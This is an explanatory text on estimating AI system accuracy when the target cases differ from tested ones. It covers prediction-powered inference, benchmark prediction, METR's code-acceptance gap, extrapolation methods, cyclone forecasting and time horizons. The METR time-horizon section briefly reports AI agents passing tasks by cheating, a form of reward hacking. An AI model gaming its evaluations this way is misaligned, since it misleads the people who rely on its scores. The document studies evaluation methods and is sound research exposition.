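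Suppose the document system's average confidence over 10,000 of the new office's documents is 82%. The clerk checks another 200, chosen at random. On these the average confidence is 81%, but the system is right on only 74%, so it is 7 points too confident. The estimate for the 10,000 is therefore 82% − 7 points = 75%. Difference of confidences gave the same figure earlier by assuming that the system was as overconfident at this office as in the test, but now the clerk has measured the overconfidence.

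The correction removes bias even if the predictor is poor. Let m be the predictor's average over all the office's documents and a the system's true accuracy on them. On average, the predictor's mean over the unlabelled documents is m and its error on the labelled ones is m − a, so the corrected estimate is m − (m − a) = a. A useless predictor that gave every document 100% would produce an estimate of 100% − 26 points = 74%, which is the clerk's figure. The predictor must not have learned from the 200 labelled documents, because its errors on them would then probably be smaller than on other documents.

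The standard error of the estimate is

√(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N).

If the errors f − y have a standard deviation of 0.36, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.36/√200, or about 2.5 points. Sampling error in the 10,000 predictions raises the total to about 2.6. An estimate from the 200 labels alone has a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or 3.1 points, and the clerk would have to check nearly 300 documents to get this down to 2.6.

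The uncorrected prediction of 82% has a standard error of under 0.4 points, so it looks far more precise than the corrected estimate or the estimate from the labels alone, but it is about 7 points too high. The correction mainly removes this bias. The corrected estimate is only modestly more precise than the labels alone. Adding another million predictions would not remove the bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges: if a judge is skewed, more comparisons only narrow the interval around a biased estimate.

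A bad enough predictor can even make the estimate less precise. If the office replaced the confidence values with coin flips, the estimate would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to 4.7 points. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight λ to give the predictions. In the example, the estimate becomes

74% + λ × (82% − 81%),

which is the clerk's figure when λ is 0 and the original method's when λ is 1. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled cases, the share of labels that the predictions save is the square of their correlation with the truth. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and saving half takes a correlation of 0.71. Most of the assessors in PredictaBoard would save almost none.

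Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the reduction in labels needed on scientific data sets where they knew all the true values and hid most of them. The table shows how many labels it took to reach a conclusion on each question.

| Question | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Are certain chemical changes more common in disordered parts of proteins? | 316 | 799 |
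| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Is the typical activity of a yeast gene above a set level? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Is the link between income and private health insurance above a set strength? | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Does income rise with age by more than a set amount? | 177 | 282 |

The predictions saved between 15% and 60% of the labels. In every case, the interval from the uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

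### The sample must come from the target cases

The proof that the bias cancels assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Suppose the system's confidence is right on average for short documents and 10 points too high for long ones. In the new office, 70% of documents are long, so the average error is 7 points. If the clerk checks only long documents, she will measure an error of 10 points and estimate an accuracy of 72%. If the office borrows labels from the original test, where only 20% of documents are long, it will measure an error of 2 points and estimate 80%.

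Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to labels from elsewhere, but only under covariate shift with known weights or under label shift. For covariate shift, the office could weight the errors on the borrowed documents by 0.375 and 3.5, as in the earlier reweighting. For label shift, they use a confusion matrix, much as in the pneumonia example. They tested this on labelled plankton images from 2013 and unlabelled ones from 2014, when the proportion of plankton had changed, and the interval contained the true count. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a related correction for AI judges, based on how often a judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

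If the labelled cases are a random sample of the target cases, the correction needs no assumption about the type of shift, because the clerk's labels will reflect even a concept shift. But such a sample can be hard to get. A lender may learn within three months that some borrowers have defaulted, and only years later that the others have repaid. The labels available in the first year are mostly defaults, and a correction based on them would make the model look much worse or better than it is, depending on what it had predicted for those borrowers.

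### Estimating a benchmark score from fifty questions

Running a language model on a full benchmark can be expensive, so researchers try to estimate its score from a few questions. Each question the model has answered is a labelled case, and researchers build the predictor from other models' results on the whole benchmark.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using the full results of at least 84 models on each. Each method used only 50 of a new model's answers. In one set of trials, the new models were a random quarter of the pool, so they resembled the models used for fitting. In another, they fitted the methods to the weaker half of the pool and tested them on the top 30%. The table gives average errors in points.

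| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Skill-and-difficulty model (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Prediction with correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

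The regression learns from the earlier models how results on the 50 questions relate to the full score. When the new models were similar to the earlier ones, it worked better than most methods that choose the questions carefully, and nine of the ten alternatives to random sampling reduced the error by more than 20% on average. When the new models were stronger, only AIPW still did better than random sampling, and the regression's error was about three times that of random sampling.

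For example, suppose the earlier models averaged 45%. With only 50 questions, part of any high score is luck, so the regression learns to move scores towards the average, say by 40% of the distance. It turns 55% into 51%, which is sensible for a model like the earlier ones. But it also turns 90% into 72%, although no earlier model came near 90% and the new model's true accuracy may well be that high. Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck, but the regression in the table was still off by 11 points with 200 questions.

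AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) is a close relative of prediction-powered inference. It predicts the new model's result on each question from the earlier models' results on that question, then uses the 50 known answers to correct the average. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model gets 60% of the 50 right. If the predictions average 58% on those 50 and 62% on the other 950, the remaining questions seem to be 4 points easier, and the estimate is

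60% + (950/1,000) × (62% − 58%) = 63.8%.

If the predictions are poor, the AIPW estimate stays close to the average of the random sample, so on an unfamiliar model it is not much worse than that average, but not much better either. It reduced the error for stronger models by about 13% with 50 questions and by only about 2% with 200.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each new model's successes and failures overlapped with those of the earlier models, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. Every method except the random sample tended to do worse on models with less of this overlap. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 pictures had a lower average error than a random sample of 100, but a higher error for the models that least resembled the earlier ones.

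They conclude that a random sample twice as large is more accurate than every other method, even when the new model is similar to the earlier ones. Their averages support this when the new model is stronger, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 gave 4.0. But when the models are similar, 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points, while the two regressions gave 2.7 to 2.9 with only 50. So earlier models' results can replace some of the questions, provided the new model is no stronger than they are, which a developer testing its best model yet can't rely on.

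Some papers report better results. According to *Scales++* (2025), tinyBenchmarks estimated full scores to within 2 points on average, using the results of 319 earlier models. But the skill-and-difficulty method in the table comes from tinyBenchmarks, and it did slightly worse than a random sample on stronger models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports better estimates from a new way of choosing questions and a more flexible regression. These gains are useful when the new model is similar to the earlier ones, but fitting the earlier models more closely does not prevent errors when the new model is unlike them.

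### From passing tests to acceptable code

Sometimes researchers measure the gap between a score that is easy to compute and the result people care about, and others then apply that gap elsewhere as a fixed adjustment. For example, programming benchmarks usually count a change to a program as correct if it passes automatic tests, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about things like readable code.

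METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, has compared the two standards twice. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do the original tasks.

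Four changes are too few to estimate a conversion factor. Even if half of all test-passing changes were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four would be acceptable. A commenter on the forum LessWrong cautioned readers of METR's results not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

The later study, METR (2026), is much larger. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written each one. The changes came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected.

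Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the raw rate was 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after adjustment.

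The adjustment is uncertain too. The 68% comes from only 47 human-written changes, so it has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which METR's margins of error don't include. If the true figure were 61%, the adjustment would raise a raw rate of 34% to 56% instead of 50%.

### Does the gap carry over?

The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. With standard errors of about 5 points each, the difference between scikit-learn and pytest is too large to be chance. But pytest and Sphinx each had only one maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or how strict that one reviewer was.

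We can use these figures to check how well a borrowed gap would have worked, by predicting each project's gap from the average of the other two.

| Project | Actual gap | Average of the other two | Error with borrowed gap | Error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 30.7 | 7.4 | 23.3 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 20.8 | 22.3 | 43.1 |

In every case, the borrowed gap gives a better estimate than no adjustment, though only slightly better for scikit-learn. These are mature open-source projects from one benchmark, so the errors could easily be larger for a company's private code. The standard for accepting code also matters. METR counted missing tests as a fault in 2025 but told the maintainers to ignore them in 2026.

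Applying the same gap to later models is riskier. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best at the time of their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the reasons for rejection had already changed from one model to the next. For example, GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Claude models by the maintainers' standards.

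A forecaster also has to decide how to adjust the estimate. For a later model that passes 95% of the tests, subtracting 24 points gives 71%, while multiplying by the ratio of the average rates, 33/58, gives 54%. The study offers little basis for choosing between them. The gap can also look very different on another scale. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes if the tests determine success, and about 8 minutes if the maintainers' decisions do. Both figures are rough because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths.

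A project with its own maintainers can measure the gap directly. Suppose it has test results for 2,000 AI-written changes, of which 60% passed. The maintainers review a random 100 and accept 35, all of which had passed. The acceptance rate estimated from these reviews alone has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference, with the test results as the predictor, reduces this only to 4.5 points. That is still smaller than any of the errors from a borrowed gap.

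The maintainers can do better by reviewing 100 changes chosen at random from those that passed. If they accept 58 of these, the estimated overall acceptance rate is 0.6 × 58% = 35%, with a standard error of about 3 points. This assumes that every change that failed the tests is unacceptable. METR checked a few failed changes and found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 problems. But OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular solution may reject other correct ones. Where that is likely, the maintainers should also review some of the changes that failed.

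## What can be said when nothing similar has been observed?

The maintainers could measure the gap because they already had AI-written changes to review. An office that is still deciding whether to buy the document system has nothing to review yet, and the old test may not cover every kind of document the office handles. Suppose that of every 100 documents, 30 are short, 50 are long and 20 are handwritten, and that the test contained no handwriting.

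Reweighting can't produce an estimate here, because the weight for handwritten documents would be their frequency in the office divided by their frequency in the test, which is zero. If the printed documents are as easy as those in the test, the ones the system gets right will make up 0.3 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 57% of all documents. The system could get all of the handwritten ones right or none of them, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 77%.

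A program that drops the handwritten documents and rescales the remaining weights would report 57/80, or 71%. That is inside the range, but it is correct only if the system reads handwriting as well as it reads the office's printed documents.

### How a case can be new

Some new cases are unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. Suppose the system was right on 90% of short digital files, 60% of long digital files and 81% of short scans, but nobody has tested it on long scans. If scanning always lowers accuracy by 9 points, accuracy on long scans will be 51%. If scanning always removes a tenth of the right answers, it will be 54%. Both estimates assume that scanning and length don't make each other worse. If errors on one blurred page lead to errors on the next, accuracy could be far lower.

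Some inputs lie beyond the observed range, such as a 200-page bundle when the longest tested document had 11 pages. The forecaster knows the bundle is longer and may have seen how the system's behavior changed with length. Handwriting, if the test included none, is a new kind of input, so there is no trend to extend.

The distinction depends partly on how someone describes the cases. If the office scores each page for legibility, handwriting gets a very low score on a familiar scale. But the system may fail on handwriting for different reasons than on blurred print, and then the trend for print will be misleading.

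### What common methods predict past the edge

Suppose the system is right on 90% of one-page documents and its accuracy falls 3 percentage points with each extra page, reaching 60% at 11 pages, the longest length tested. The table shows the predictions of four methods for longer documents.

| Method | 12 pages | 20 pages | 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 63% | 63% | 63% |
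| Decision tree | 61.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Straight line | 57% | 33% | −27% |
| Gaussian process | 60% ± 4 | 72% ± 20 | 75% ± 20 |

For any document longer than 11 pages, nearest neighbours averages the results for 9, 10 and 11 pages, because those are the closest lengths. The tree puts every such document in its last group, with those of 10 and 11 pages. A random forest averages many such trees, so its predictions also level off. For example, the forests in ADeLe would give about the same estimate for a question far harder than any in their training data as for the hardest questions in that data. The straight line continues the trend, but it soon predicts impossible values.

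A Gaussian process starts with a prior guess and assumes that results at nearby points are similar. In the simplest case, with one past result at distance d from the new point,

prediction = prior guess + c × (past result − prior guess),

standard deviation = prior spread × √(1 − c²),

where c = exp(−d²/2ℓ²) and ℓ sets how quickly the influence of a past result fades. The figures in the table use only the result at 11 pages, with a prior guess of 75%, a prior spread of 20 points and an ℓ of 5 pages. Close to 11 pages, the prediction stays near 60%. Farther away, c falls to zero and the prediction returns to 75%, even though accuracy had been falling steadily. The wide margin shows that the estimate means little, but somebody who reads only the central figure would think the system does better on 40 pages than on 11. The margin is also only as good as the prior spread, which far from the data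 no past result can correct.

### Predicting from a known case and a difference

Some methods can go further by learning how results change between cases. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues developed one called bilinear transduction, which Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, describe. It predicts the value at a new point x from a known case x′, called the anchor, and the difference between the two:

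prediction for x = f(x − x′) · g(x′).

Here f turns the difference into a short list of numbers, and g turns the anchor into a list of the same length. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Both f and g are neural networks trained on pairs of past cases. The anchor serves as a comparable and the difference as an adjustment, but the effect of a difference can depend on the anchor.

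For example, suppose a system gets a document right only if it reads every page correctly, and that it reads each page correctly 98% of the time. Its accuracy on x pages is then

0.98^x = 0.98^(x − x′) × 0.98^(x′),

so one number in each list is enough. If the tested documents have 1 to 10 pages, a 15-page document is outside the range. But an 8-page anchor is inside it, and the missing difference of 7 pages also occurs in the test, for instance between documents of 2 and 9 pages. The prediction is 0.868 × 0.851, or 74%. The largest difference in the test is 9 pages, so the method can reach 19 pages and no further.

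The method thus turns a value beyond the range into a new combination of a familiar anchor and a familiar difference. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions. The training data must contain the anchors and the differences, each combined with enough of the others. The true values must have low rank, which means that adding up a few products of the kind above reproduces them exactly. And the training cases must vary enough to determine all of those products. If the squared error in training is also small enough, the squared error on the new cases is at most

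training error × κ² × (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

M limits the size of the true values, σ is small if the training cases vary too little, and κ grows as the data cover the necessary combinations more thinly. κ is at least 3 by definition, so the theorem always allows the error to be more than nine times the training error. If M and σ are both 1, it allows the error to be 585 times the training error.

In most tests on simple curves, the method was trained on inputs between 20 and 40 and predicted the values from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50. It predicted periodic and sawtooth curves accurately, while ordinary neural networks fitted the training points but failed outside the training range. It was much less accurate on a polynomial, for which the training inputs ran from −1 to 1. The researchers explain that periodic curves have low rank because of their symmetries. That can't be the whole reason, since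 a polynomial can also be written as a sum of a limited number of products. For example, (Δ + x′)² = Δ² + 2Δx′ + x′², where Δ is the difference. Even on suitable curves, the predictions were accurate only as far beyond the training range as that range was wide.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated robots and on finding where to grasp an object. In the pushing task, for example, all the training goals were on one side of the table and all the test goals on the other. In the slider task, a robot learned to strike balls with masses of 60 to 130 and then had to strike balls with masses of 5 to 15. The table gives average errors. The third method receives the anchor and the difference but feeds them to an ordinary network.

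| Task | Linear model | Neural network | Anchor and difference, ordinary network | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Pushing an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Striking a ball of new mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Placing a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |
| Grasping mugs, bottles and teapots | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |

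Giving a model the anchor and the difference helped little without the product form, so most of the gain comes from assuming that form. The reaching task is simple enough that a linear model did as well as bilinear transduction. With the robot hand, bilinear transduction had less than half the error of the other methods, but still about four times the error of the expert demonstrations.

Applying this to an AI system's successes would require describing the cases in a way that lets us subtract one from another. This is easy with page counts and masses, but nobody knows how to subtract a chemistry question from a legal one. Choosing an anchor is also hard when there are many candidates. *Compositional Conservatism* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2024) trains a separate program to move from an unfamiliar situation back towards familiar ones, and uses the situation it reaches as the anchor. This generally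 improved four existing methods for learning robot control from recorded data.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

AI weather models learn from several decades of records, which may not include the strongest possible storms. An event that is physically possible but absent from the record is called a gray swan. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how a model called FourCastNet handles such events by removing strong storms from its training data.

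The researchers trained 25 versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015, five on each of five data sets. The first set was complete. For the second, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For comparison, they removed as many samples at random from the third set but kept the strong cyclones. They removed strong cyclones only in the western Pacific from the fourth set, and only in the North Atlantic from the fifth.

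The models were then tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5. The versions trained without strong cyclones typically forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast began after the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, these versions predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all forecasts from the versions with complete or randomly reduced data fell below 970 hPa. The mistaken forecasts looked like ordinary forecasts of a Category 3 storm, with no sign of error.

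All these versions did about equally well on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. Someone who used those results to estimate their accuracy on the strongest storms would have given them all the same estimate and missed the problem.

The versions trained on strong cyclones from another ocean did much better. They forecast that every tested storm in the basin whose strong storms were left out would intensify, and for many storms they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the versions trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as those trained on complete data. The remaining gap may be due to having fewer intense storms in the training data.

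Both results involve new combinations of familiar features. The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones had still seen plenty of tropical weather, and many pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics. They failed when the two were combined, but models partly succeeded when they had to combine strong cyclones from one ocean with the conditions of another. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the physics of the storms. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones in every ocean, whereas storms at higher latitudes draw on temperature differences and have a different relation between wind and pressure. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the same mechanism is at work, and can't tell this from the range of each measurement.

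FourCastNet is an older model, and the researchers expect other models to share its weakness but haven't tested this. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three newer models with a leading physics-based system on 178 cyclones. The best one, FGN, predicted storm location better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But the two newer models in that comparison tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based system came closer. Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove strong storms from the training data, so their results don't show whether the newer models can forecast storms stronger than any they were trained on.

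### METR's longest tasks

A similar problem arises when a language model succeeds on nearly everything in a test. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time t, the curve can be written as

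chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls with length. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, since the chance is one half when t = h.

The horizon h, where the curve crosses 50%, is within the range of task lengths tested if the agent fails on most of the longest tasks, and beyond that range if it succeeds on most of them. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through these two points gives a horizon of 64 hours. If the agent succeeded on 80% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be 280 hours, and at 70% it would be 30 hours. With only a handful of long tasks, one more success or failure can change the success rate by more than 5 points.

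Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added in May 2026, at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The earlier estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

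Small scoring choices also matter more near the edge of what has been observed. METR's reviewers look for runs in which an agent passed by cheating. The June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. Counting cheated runs as successes rather than failures raises the curve, and a small change in the curve's height moves the crossing point a long way.

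The choice of tasks affects estimates even for models well within the range. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and re-evaluated the same models, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The curve also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The old suite had too few tasks longer than 16 hours to show whether there is another flat or steep stretch there.

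Other test suites have reached their limits too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved so many of them that the estimate of its time horizon is only a range, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers' earlier median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

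METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker where a task required judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the title of METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

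Testing longer tasks extends the range of observed cases, but longer tasks also differ in other ways. METR notes that its original tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A project that takes a person several months usually involves other people and unclear goals, so it may be a new kind of case as well as a longer one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's curve greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google. He reports that the length of task AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predict.

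### Choosing between bounds, refusals, trials and labels

A range is easy to compute and needs no assumption about the unfamiliar cases. Whether the range of 57% to 77% is enough for the office depends on the accuracy it needs. If it needs only 50%, it can buy the system, and if it needs 80%, it should not. If it needs 65%, the range doesn't settle whether to buy, and neither will further analysis of the old test, just as no one could tell from the loan files whether the factory would close.

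The range is as wide as the share of unfamiliar cases, so it gives no information about a single handwritten document. It also often doesn't show which of two systems is more accurate. The rival system from earlier, which is right on 80% of short printed documents and 75% of long ones, gets a range of 61.5% to 81.5%. Printed documents add 4.5 points more to its overall accuracy than to the first system's, but if it is more than 22.5 points worse on handwriting, it will be less accurate overall. An extra assumption can narrow the range. If the first system reads handwriting no better than long printed documents, its overall accuracy is at most 57% + 0.2 × 60% = 69%. This assumption is plausible, but the office can't check it from the test.

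Another option is to give no estimate for the unfamiliar cases and keep the system away from them. The office could send all handwritten documents, a fifth of its work, to a clerk and expect the system to be 71% accurate on the rest. This requires recognising the unfamiliar cases. If a filter catches only 15 of the 20 handwritten documents, the system's accuracy on the remaining 85 could be from 67% to 73%.

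An unfamiliar case is harder to recognize when the input looks ordinary and only the outcome is new. Some of the cyclone forecasts began a day before the storm became stronger than any in the training data. A check of the starting conditions would probably have found nothing unusual, but the forecasts still failed.

A forecaster can instead build cases between the old ones and the target. An office with 200-page bundles could try the system on 20-page documents, check the results, and continue with 40, 80 and 160 pages only if accuracy falls as expected. Each estimate then extends only about as far beyond the data as bilinear transduction did on suitable curves. Each stage takes time, and any errors along the way can do harm. The trials can also miss a sudden failure, for example if the system can't hold more than 170 pages at once. For METR, building intermediate cases means finding tasks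 that take people days or weeks, and either paying somebody to do them or guessing how long they would take.

Some nearer cases are too dangerous to create or too rare to observe, so they have to be simulated. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until a weather model produced a storm like Sandy, which struck the American east coast in 2012. The simulated storm's pressure fell more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. But the model cannot represent a hurricane's core in detail, and they don't know how much this matters. A system that does well on such storms may still fail on real ones that differ from the simulation.

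The most direct solution is to collect labels, and even a few can help a lot if they all come from the unfamiliar group. Suppose the clerk checks the system's answers on 50 randomly chosen handwritten documents and finds 20 of them right. Its estimated accuracy on handwriting is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Because only a fifth of the documents are handwritten, this adds 1.4 points of uncertainty to the overall estimate of 57% + 0.2 × 40% = 65%. A random sample of 50 from all the office's documents would include only about 10 handwritten ones.

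Testing takes the clerk's time and, more importantly, requires obtaining the cases first. The office can collect handwritten letters before it buys anything. But a weather service that wants to check a model on Category 5 cyclones has to wait for them to occur, which happens five to seven times a year worldwide on average. It may have to wait much longer for a storm stronger than any on record.
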